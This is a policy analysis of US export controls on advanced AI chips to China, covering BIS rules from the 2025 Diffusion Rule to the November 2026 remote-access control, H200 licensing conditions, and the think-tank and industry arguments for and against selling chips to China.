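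### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last major step was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier rules had restricted exports to China and to countries that might pass chips on to it. The 2025 rule required a licence for advanced accelerators worldwide, with looser requirements for destinations the US government trusted more. WilmerHale describes its purpose as managing how computing power spread across the world.

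BIS divided the world into three groups (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). Buyers in 18 allied countries could receive unlimited numbers of chips unless they had a parent company in an arms-embargoed country. China and the other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Every other country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and could receive up to twice as much if its government made security commitments. Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer a year, about 1,700 H100s, did not need a licence.

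The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. Without this control, a company that could not buy the chips to train such a model might have obtained the finished weights instead. The rule also set conditions for large cloud companies, including limits on how much of their computing power they could place in particular countries.

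BIS published the rule in January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply. A few days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) cites protests from industry and US allies. BIS argued that the rule would burden American companies and downgrade dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status.

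The announcement left the older controls on China in place but did not replace the Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS warned in guidance issued the same month that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking US law, because Huawei might have had them made without the required licence. BIS also warned sellers to look closely at data centres that trained models for Chinese companies, in case the work supported weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training raised no such issue, so Chinese companies could apparently go on renting chips they were not allowed to buy.

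### The H20 loses its exemption

In April 2025, a month before it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the administration began requiring a licence for sales of the H20. BIS did this without changing the published thresholds, by sending Nvidia an "is informed" letter. Export law allows BIS to use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on particular goods from one company. The letter covered the H20 and any other Nvidia chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect speed or a combination of the two. The government said it acted because buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

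A letter takes effect much faster than a regulation, and BIS can aim it at the exact feature that makes a chip useful. But it binds only the recipient, and officials can reverse the policy just as quickly. They did so that summer, agreeing to license the H20 in return for a share of the revenue.

### January 2026: a route for the H200

On 15 January 2026 BIS put a more permissive policy into the regulations. An American exporter can now get case-by-case review for a chip bound for China or Macau if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips above either limit still face a presumption of denial.

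The limits fit chips that were already on the market. Nvidia's H200 is well within them, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is less than half a percent below the TPP limit. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits. By limiting memory speed as well, BIS blocked the approach Nvidia had taken with the H20, which combined weak arithmetic performance with very fast memory.

BIS justified the change as a way to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It attached conditions that were meant to keep China from gaining computing power at the expense of US customers:

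- **Volume cap:** the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- **American orders first:** the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips.
- **Foundry capacity:** the exporter must certify that the sale will not divert production capacity from similar or better chips for US users.
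- **Testing:** an independent American laboratory must check a sample from each shipment in the United States and confirm the chip's specifications.

If Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American users, for example, the cap allows 500,000 for China. The calculation includes all American shipments since the product's launch, so chips installed in the United States years ago still add to the allowance. Because the cap applies to each product separately, it does not limit the total computing power that China can buy. A chip designed only for China would have an allowance of zero, because it would have no American sales.

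The foundry certification does not mention memory or packaging, which can be scarcer than logic dies. Only the broader promise not to delay American orders would cover a shortage of either, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that sales to China caused a particular delay.

Exporters must also certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, describe the buyer's security measures and list any Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely. Much of this information has to come from the Chinese buyer. BIS expected the policy to add about 100 licence applications a year.

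### Chinese companies outside China

The January policy did not cover sales to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Licence applications for those sales still faced a presumption of denial, but some companies doubted whether they needed a licence at all, because of how BIS had handled the Diffusion Rule.

The licence requirement based on a buyer's headquarters dated from November 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved it, for the most powerful chips, to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether the requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that sellers still needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed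 country, even if the buyer was located elsewhere.

According to ChinaTalk, a disclosure by the House of Representatives in November 2026 showed that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the technology company Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. The May guidance made clear that Chinese subsidiaries could not simply buy such chips, but it did not address a subsidiary that rented them from a Malaysian owner.

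In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the change for a year in November, and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the extension to a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports. The suspension matters less for advanced accelerators, because supplying them to a firm with a Chinese parent requires a licence whether or not the parent is on the list.

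### November 2026: the control on rented computing

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule that directly addresses chip rental, effective three days later. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule to prevent the use of remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. In the full text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS argues that China could use rented chips to train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The text calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, as a recent executive order requires.

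The central provision applies in every country outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total.

Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s, or 95 standard servers. With Nvidia's newer B300 chips, four racks of 72 are enough to exceed the limit. The limit also covers clusters that are much too small to train a leading model but could run finished models for many users. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence.

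The threshold applies to the total access that Chinese companies receive, regardless of the size of the data centre. An operator with 50,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without reaching it, but renting 300 to each of three Chinese companies would exceed it, because the total would be 900. Splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the limit if the sites share work over a network, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". An intermediary also counts as providing access, for example if a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese customer.

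The obligation continues after delivery, because BIS treats a later change of use as a transfer within the country. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt.

BIS will review applications case by case but has not said what factors it will consider. The rule could leave much of the rental business intact if BIS approves applications generously, or act as a ban if it processes them slowly. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

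### Recommendation systems and the 90-day deadline

Operators do not need a licence for computing power that Chinese companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, but the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. BIS believes these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion covers software that ranks, filters or suggests existing content, but not software that generates text, images or code.

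Checking what a tenant does with the chips is difficult because the same accelerators can do both kinds of work. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this is ByteDance, which uses AI for recommendations but also develops language models. If BIS accepts tenants' descriptions of their work without technical evidence, much of the region's rented capacity could qualify.

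Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant" in this clause, but A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to assume that it means more than 12 million TPP. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer when the period ends.

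### Was renting already illegal?

BIS also claims that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. It now reads "for an entity" in the October 2023 rule to include any Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

This older control depends on the share of a data centre that is rented out, while the new one depends on the total computing power rented. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company. The 600 come to about 9.5 million TPP, below the new threshold, but they are 60 percent of the data centre's total, so on BIS's reading the operator's supplier needed a licence. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents out 1,000, the share is only 10 percent, but the rental falls under the new control because it comes to 15.8 million TPP.

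Companies had good reason to think renting computing power was legal. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was outside its rules, and repeated that position in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls the new claims about past arrangements contestable.

BIS's power to impose parts of the new control is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit authority over remote computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. The agency can argue that it is regulating where chips go and what their owners do with them, which export law already covers. That argument is strongest when a seller knows about the Chinese tenants before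 shipping the chips, and weaker when an operator already owns the chips and has not moved them.

### Five more countries and tighter foundry checks

The November rule introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia because of the risk of diversion. The same requirement applies to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. When BIS reviews applications, it will consider how well each government's export controls work and how much that government cooperates with American enforcement. American-owned buyers are exempt in all five countries if their suppliers file monthly reports.

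The five countries now face a stricter policy than most of the countries that BIS added in 2023. Applications to export to those 2023 countries generally get a presumption of approval, as do applications for the United Arab Emirates, where some approved companies need no licence at all. The exemption for American companies lets the largest cloud providers keep getting chips, but it depends on who owns the company and does not guarantee that the chips stay where they are. The Commerce Department has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

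BIS no longer lets foundries rely on transistor counts when a chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in China, one of the five countries or most of the other countries under chip controls. The designer now generally needs approved or authorised status, or the foundry needs a licence. Holland & Knight warn that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. ChinaTalk cites a *Financial Times* report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

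### The end of the Diffusion Rule

Finally, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country groups, allocations and control on model weights. It kept the part that extends the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination. Without that extension, an accelerator built into a foreign-made server could have fallen outside American jurisdiction in some countries, and the new control on data centres would have been easier to avoid.

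Poland and Switzerland, which the Diffusion Rule would have limited to fixed allocations, can again import accelerators without a cap. A seller needs a licence to ship there only if a restricted party or use is involved, such as a buyer with a Chinese parent or a data centre with too many Chinese tenants. Diverters could therefore move their business to countries not on the list. The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add such countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, but some chips may already have been diverted by then.

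## The case for withholding chips from China

Supporters of strict controls want the United States to keep far more AI computing power than China and argue that selling accelerators to China gives that advantage away. They include researchers at several Washington think tanks, members of Congress from both parties and the AI company Anthropic.

Supporters of withholding chips disagree about how much to withhold. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, told a House hearing in April 2026 that the government should license no advanced AI chips for China at all. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, had proposed a looser limit in August 2025. His committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* describes a threshold slightly above the best chips that China can make at scale. The threshold would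 rise as Chinese chips improved. Moolenaar also wanted to hold China's total AI compute to 10 percent of America's.

Congress may soon write part of this view into law. Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which still has to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

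### A lead in total computing power

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argues that the American lead in AI rests only on chips, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. With more compute, American companies can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, so a lead in chips should also produce a lead in algorithms.

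Supporters of withholding chips argue that China's total computing power matters more than the quality of a single chip or server. The White House had reportedly approved H200 sales partly because Huawei's CloudMatrix system performed as well as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), Moolenaar replied that CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips to match the Nvidia rack, and that China cannot make enough of them.

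McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, the largest operating when McGuire wrote.

But McGuire wrote before BIS capped H200 sales in January 2026, and 3 million is far above the cap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, estimates the cap at the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. According to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), that is still more than twice the 390,000 H200-equivalents it expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. CNAS concedes that if exports stay fixed while American compute keeps tripling every year, the American lead will widen anyway. It worries more that Washington will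 raise the cap with each new generation of chips. Nvidia has told investors that it no longer sells licensed H200s to China, so those exports have stopped for now.

### The B30A: half the chip at half the price

In 2025 Nvidia wanted to sell China a weaker Blackwell chip, the B30A. Press reports described it as half a B300, with one logic die instead of two and four stacks of memory instead of eight, at about half the price. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours controls, examined the proposal in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

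IFP estimated the B30A's TPP at 30,000, more than 12 times that of the H20. (Half of the B300's 54,000 would be 27,000, or about 11 times.) Its main objection, though, was that halving a chip does little to hold back a customer who can buy twice as many. IFP compared the cost of two clusters with the same total processing speed and memory bandwidth:

- **Servers:** a B30A server would cost about 55 percent as much as a B300 server, so twice as many would cost 1.1 times as much.
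- **Networking:** twice as many chips need about twice as much networking equipment.
- **Energy:** a B300 server draws about 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, so two B30A servers use about 0.8 times as much.

In a typical training cluster, servers account for 71 percent of these costs, networking for 19 percent and energy for 10 percent. The relative cost of the B30A cluster is therefore:

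0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

A Chinese company would pay roughly a fifth to a quarter more than an American one for the same capability, and IFP thinks state subsidies could easily cover the difference. The exact premium is uncertain because the prices and power figures are guesses based on the H20 and H200, but it would have to be several times larger to make such a cluster unaffordable for China's biggest technology companies.

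IFP then forecast how much new AI compute each country would acquire in 2026 under different export policies. It made each forecast twice, once assuming elastic supply, where manufacturers make extra chips for China, and once assuming fixed supply, where every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for everyone else.

| Policy in 2026 | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, fixed supply |
|---|---|---|
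| Ban on exports, no smuggling | 31-fold | 31-fold |
| Ban, but smugglers take 4 percent of US chips | 11.7-fold | 11.2-fold |
| China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0-fold | 3.3-fold |
| China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| All US chip companies sell heavily to China | 1.6-fold | China leads 1.1-fold |

The sales themselves cause most of the fall in the advantage. Even if manufacturers could make the extra chips without delaying any American orders, the advantage would shrink from 31-fold to 4-fold in the most cautious export scenario. Smuggling alone would remove more than 60 percent of the 31-fold advantage, so a ban without enforcement achieves much less than the first row suggests.

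The 31-fold figure is also fragile because IFP divides by a very small estimate of Chinese production, equal to 167,000 B300s. If China made twice as many, the advantage under a perfect ban would be about 15-fold. The advantage would change much less in the scenarios with large exports, where imported chips make up most of China's total.

President Trump declined to allow the B30A and approved the older H200 instead. McGuire points out that the H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A would have had, which makes it a strong chip for running models.

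### Scarce production and the price of an H200

Even someone unconcerned about China's AI industry might object to exports that delay American orders. The January policy requires exporters to certify that their sales won't cause such delays, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examines whether Nvidia could honestly certify this.

IFP found only weak public evidence that selling China H200s already in stock would harm American buyers. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 of them in late 2025, and its combined quarterly sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 to 23,000 in just over a year. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at about $27,000, while online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000. An American company willing to pay $27,000 might therefore lose out, but some large customers had reportedly already paid less than $20,000.

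Newly made H200s are different, because they compete with better chips for parts. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 uses eight stacks of the same type. If memory makers cannot produce any more, each H200 made for China uses the memory of three quarters of a B200:

B200s displaced per H200 = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

Producing 100,000 H200s for China would thus prevent or delay the production of 75,000 B200s. The B200 is much faster, so the computing power lost is greater than the computing power sold. Using TPP:

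processing power forgone ÷ processing power exported = 0.75 × 36,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1.7

IFP gets the same ratio from the chips' 8-bit speeds. For every H200 that China gains, American customers lose the equivalent of 1.7 H200s, so the gap between the two countries narrows by the equivalent of 2.7 H200s.

IFP calls this a maximum, because it assumes that memory supply is completely fixed. If Chinese orders lead manufacturers to make more memory, only part of what goes into the H200s comes at the expense of B200s, and the loss falls in proportion:

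| Share of the memory taken from B200s | B200s displaced by 100,000 H200s | Computing power lost per H200 exported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 75,000 | 1.7 H200s |
| 59 percent | 44,000 | 1.0 H200 |
| 25 percent | about 19,000 | 0.4 H200s |
| None | 0 | 0 |

American customers lose more than China gains only if at least 59 percent of the memory would otherwise have gone into B200s. That was plausible for 2026, because all three makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold their output for the year, and Micron could meet only half to two thirds of demand. In March 2026, while waiting for Beijing to approve H200 imports, Nvidia reportedly moved manufacturing capacity from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which suggests that the two chips compete for capacity.

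The assumption is much weaker over several years. Samsung planned to add almost 50 percent to its capacity by the end of 2026, mostly for the next generation of memory, and SK Hynix and Micron expect new plants to start mass production in 2027 at the earliest. A long-term Chinese order could help pay for such a plant.

If logic dies were scarce instead of memory, an H200 would displace about half of a two-die B200, and the loss would be about 1.1 H200s. Some of the displaced B200s would have gone to other countries. If that share were a quarter, as in IFP's division of chips between the United States and its partners in its B30A forecasts, the American loss in the memory example would fall from 1.7 to 1.3 H200s, and the partners would bear the rest. CNAS criticises the January policy because its supply conditions protect customers in the United States but not in partner countries.

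Supporters of controls also cite scarcity in answering chip companies that say they need Chinese revenue to fund research. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), a newsletter from the advocacy group FDD Action, argues that companies in a sellers' market can earn that revenue elsewhere. This argument, like the 1.7 ratio, holds only while demand exceeds supply.

### Military suppliers and civilian users

Gregory Allen, who worked on AI at the US Department of Defense, says in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that Washington and Beijing both consider the technology "foundational to the future of military superiority". CNAS thinks the January policy's ban on military users is almost impossible to enforce.

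Once chips are in China, the buyer can pass them to another organisation or let it use them over a network. A cloud company such as Alibaba is unlikely to report a remote user against the wishes of the Communist Party, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. CNAS also cites research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology on organisations that had won several AI contracts with the Chinese military. Almost three quarters of them were civilian companies that reported no state ownership.

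The Pentagon also buys AI this way, through contracts worth a total of $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But because China's army does so, a list of banned military organisations leaves out many of the army's suppliers.

In January 2026, Moolenaar cited DeepSeek as an example in a letter described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). He wrote that Nvidia had given the company extensive technical support and that the Chinese military had since adopted DeepSeek's models. He asked the Commerce Department to enforce the ban on military use even if that ended H200 exports altogether. According to MeriTalk, he argued that if Nvidia could not rule out military use by its Chinese customers, a promise on a licence application gave little assurance.

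This reasoning is weak for a single military system, which needs few chips. Withholding hundreds of thousands of chips from commercial companies makes more sense if the military benefits mainly from the advanced models those companies develop.

Chip controls mostly harm people who have nothing to do with the army. Supporters of controls do not really dispute this. Anthropic says its concern is the Communist Party and it does not seek to undermine the Chinese people's interests. Yet some of the evidence that controls work is also evidence of civilian harm. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen's Senate testimony from December 2025, quotes a Tencent executive who said tighter controls would widen the gap between China and the United States in AI adoption, which includes the use of AI by ordinary businesses.

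The defence is that nobody has found a reliable way to supply only civilians. CNAS supports technology that reports a chip's location, but a military user can still use a chip in an approved data centre remotely. Moolenaar's rolling threshold would reduce the harm to civilians somewhat, because Chinese companies could buy chips slightly better than those made in China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used less measured language in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), comparing the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison obscures the difficulty of separating civilian from military users, since nuclear weapons have no civilian customers.

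### What a delay is worth

RUSI's *Deepseek* (2025) makes the common objection that export controls have "only delayed, not stopped" Chinese progress. Many supporters of controls would agree. According to WorldECR (2025), Allen himself concluded in 2025 that a lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic even with extremely aggressive controls.

Supporters of chip controls think a lead of only a year or two could matter. Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform economies and armed forces by 2028, and believes that tighter controls, together with measures against the copying of American models, could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. The leading country would be the first to use such systems, for example to find weaknesses in an opponent's computer networks. Anthropic also argues that companies in a close race have less time for safety testing. It also has a commercial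 interest in controls, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs chips that they would otherwise bid for.

The value of a delay therefore depends on what happens during it. A Brookings article argues that loosening controls may be right if superintelligence isn't imminent. If AI improves gradually over decades, being a year ahead in 2028 is worth less, and any push the controls give to China's own chip industry matters more.

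Allen argues that export controls do not always speed up China's chip industry. China came to dominate solar cells and became highly competitive in electric cars without American export controls, and foreign companies helped build up its suppliers in both industries. For semiconductors, he cites a Bernstein Research review as evidence that technical difficulty predicts China's progress better than the presence of controls does.

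Huawei is his most telling example of controls that worked. In 2019 it launched an AI accelerator made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a year before Nvidia released its A100 using the same generation of technology. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, the supplier it needed to fill its orders.

Allen accepts that American pressure made China want to be more self-reliant. After Washington acted against ZTE in 2018, the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to replacing American technology, although no significant controls yet applied to YMTC. Allen distinguishes this desire from the ability to act on it. But China's success in solar panels and cars shows only that it can succeed without controls, not that controls add nothing to its effort.

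Allen also asks what China would do if the United States offered to sell it unlimited nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards, because it could never count on the sales continuing. Allen is mainly thinking of chipmaking machines, and the analogy fits them better than finished chips. Engineers can take an H200 chip apart, but they still need advanced machines to make one.

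Sales might also slow China by taking customers from Huawei, though IFP doubts they would. Huawei already cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so it would lose few orders, and Beijing can guarantee it more orders by restricting imports.

### Evidence that would change the argument

A large rise in Chinese production would weaken this case most. If Chinese factories made large numbers of chips as good as the H200, Moolenaar's rolling threshold would allow H200 sales, and McGuire's two- to three-year boost would shrink. Moolenaar and McGuire would both want proof that the dies came from Chinese factories, since TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in breach of US controls.

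IFP acknowledges that its objection to new H200 production would disappear if memory, packaging and logic dies were all in good supply. Its argument about Huawei's market would be weaker if Beijing cut support for domestic chips whenever American ones were available. So far, Beijing has tended instead to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips.

A reliable way to identify a chip's users, including remote ones, would answer much of the military objection to selling China chips. It would not satisfy people who want to limit China's total compute, because even purely commercial use would narrow the American lead.

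The November 2026 rule on rented computing may test Anthropic's position. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones by relying on their own talent, exploiting gaps in the controls and training on the output of American models. If the government closes the gaps and American companies stop the copying, Chinese models should fall further behind. If they keep up anyway, computing power matters less than supporters of controls believe.

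## The case for selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agrees that national security justifies some limits on what his company sells to China, but he wants American chipmakers to compete for Chinese customers within those limits. In remarks prepared for Congress in December 2026, he argued that banning all sales would push China to build up its own chip industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that members of the Trump administration back this argument and that Nvidia has a financial incentive to make it. In 2025 Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

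Supporters of sales usually want American buyers to come first. The Next Web quotes Huang as telling reporters in December 2025 that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", while Nvidia offered China the most competitive chips it could.

### Keeping developers on American technology

According to Nvidia's *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), which includes its annual report, more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and the company's other software tools. The programs they publish make Nvidia's chips more useful to other customers. Chinese engineers add to this software as long as they can buy the chips, but if they can't, they write for Huawei's CANN instead, find its faults and build the tools it lacks.

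The effect could reach well beyond China. When a Chinese company publishes a model tuned for Huawei's chips, a data centre in Indonesia or Brazil has a reason to buy those chips too. Nvidia told investors that this had already begun and that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger groups of developers and customers "to challenge us worldwide".

Several officials have argued similarly. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said in 2025 that the United States should not hand the whole Chinese market to Huawei, which could use its sales there to grow and then compete abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, predicted in January 2026 that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express'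 *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

China's dependence on American chips might also give Washington power over Beijing. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to that of a drug dealer who hooks customers first and then exploits their habit. Chips already in China would keep working after a cutoff, but if the world's computing power kept growing at recent rates, they would soon make up a much smaller share of it.

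Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects this idea. He wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese cannot be made "addicted" because they are determined to build their own chip industry, and that sales only give them a boost while they do so. Amodei is talking about the Chinese government's plans and Huang about what Chinese engineers prefer to use, so both could be right. Their disagreement then depends on whether Beijing can make companies give up hardware they would rather buy.

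### What Chinese revenue is worth

Designing an accelerator costs about the same whether a company sells a thousand or a million, so a larger market pays for more research. Nvidia spent $76.7 billion on research and development from its founding in 1993 to early 2026. China accounted for $17 billion of the company's revenue, or 13 percent, in the last full fiscal year before Washington restricted the H20, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* (2025).

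Nvidia lost most of that business in 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April, but also a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments after the licence requirement arrived that month. The charge covers goods and contracts that had lost their value, not the sales Nvidia missed afterwards. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia recovered $180 million of the charge in the following quarter by selling H20 stock outside China.

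These losses seem unlikely to hold back Nvidia's research now. In the three months to 25 October 2026, the company made a net profit of $65.3 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*), equal to 85 percent of its research spending over more than three decades. Huang said in August 2026 that "unconstrained growth would be a lot higher", which implies that Nvidia had more demand than it could supply. A company short of supply gains less from selling to China, because it would have sold some of those chips elsewhere.

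### Huawei's home market

The same revenue would matter much more to Huawei. A company that is behind needs customers who will tolerate its early products and report problems, and its suppliers need large orders to gain experience. If American controls reserve the Chinese market for Huawei, it gets both. Nvidia may not need the $17 billion, but the United States could still want to keep it from going to Huawei. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports that President Trump gave a similar reason for allowing H200 sales, saying they would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips.

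A chip has to be good enough to win those customers. Fortune noted in August 2025 that Nvidia's products were still ahead of anything made in China, but that Chinese chips might soon be better than the ones Washington let Nvidia sell there. Supporters of sales therefore have a reason to favor raising the limit on what Nvidia can sell as Huawei improves. That would resemble John Moolenaar's rolling threshold, but without his ceiling on China's total computing power.

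The weakness in this argument, which the Institute for Progress raised, is that Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Supporters can reply that investment depends on expected demand, since a chip plant takes years to build and needs buyers when it opens. Selling H200s therefore probably does little to slow Huawei while it is short of chips, but could do more once Chinese factories can make plenty.

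Huang has also played down the military risk, arguing that China's military would avoid relying on American chips for security reasons. This is plausible for hardware inside a weapon, but it does not cover a model that a commercial company trains on Nvidia chips and lets the military use.

### Permission as something to trade

People with no strong view on Huawei or CUDA could still support sales because the United States might get something in return. China controls most of the world's rare earth refining, and permission to buy chips is one of the few things Washington can offer that Chinese companies want. Even a negotiator who believes the sales do some harm could accept them in exchange for a larger concession from China.

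Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

Using export permission as a bargaining tool also weakens the argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips. Developers commit to a supplier only if they expect it to stay, and every Chinese buyer has a reason to keep Huawei as a second source if Washington might withdraw permission at the next summit. Washington changed course on the H20 twice in 2025 alone. Permission also gives Washington less leverage if China does not want the chips, and Beijing has itself restricted H200 purchases.

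### From a 15 percent share to a 25 percent tariff

The Trump administration has tried two ways of charging for access. In August 2025 it licensed some H20 sales, and officials told Nvidia they expected the government to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue. Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reports that Trump confirmed the arrangement and called the H20 "obsolete". AMD, which also made a chip for the Chinese market, was to pay the same share.

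Nvidia had thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter, and the government's 15 percent charge on that would have been $300 million to $750 million. Nvidia made only about $60 million under the licences, 15 percent of which is $9 million. The government never published a regulation setting out the charge.

The lack of a regulation mattered because the charge had a doubtful legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering a licence application. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corporation* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo, which had little to do with the harbour services exporters used. A 15 percent share of revenue also rises with the value of the goods. The government might have answered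 that Nvidia had agreed to pay, or that chips going directly from Taiwan to China are not exports from an American state.

Officials designed the H200 arrangement of December 2025 differently. Trump announced that the United States would receive a 25 percent share, which the administration collects as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but Nvidia's licence requires an inspection in the United States before they go to China, so they enter the country as imports and the tariff applies. Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* explains that this route lets the government take its share without breaking the ban on export taxes.

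The tariff has a firmer basis than the first arrangement had, because the government plainly can tax imports. A challenger could still argue that it is a disguised export tax, since the chips enter the United States only to be re-exported. Nvidia has warned investors that the tariff could lead to litigation and that the company may not be able to pass the cost on to customers. A 25 percent charge on the full price of an H200, reportedly offered to Chinese buyers at $27,000, would be $6,750.

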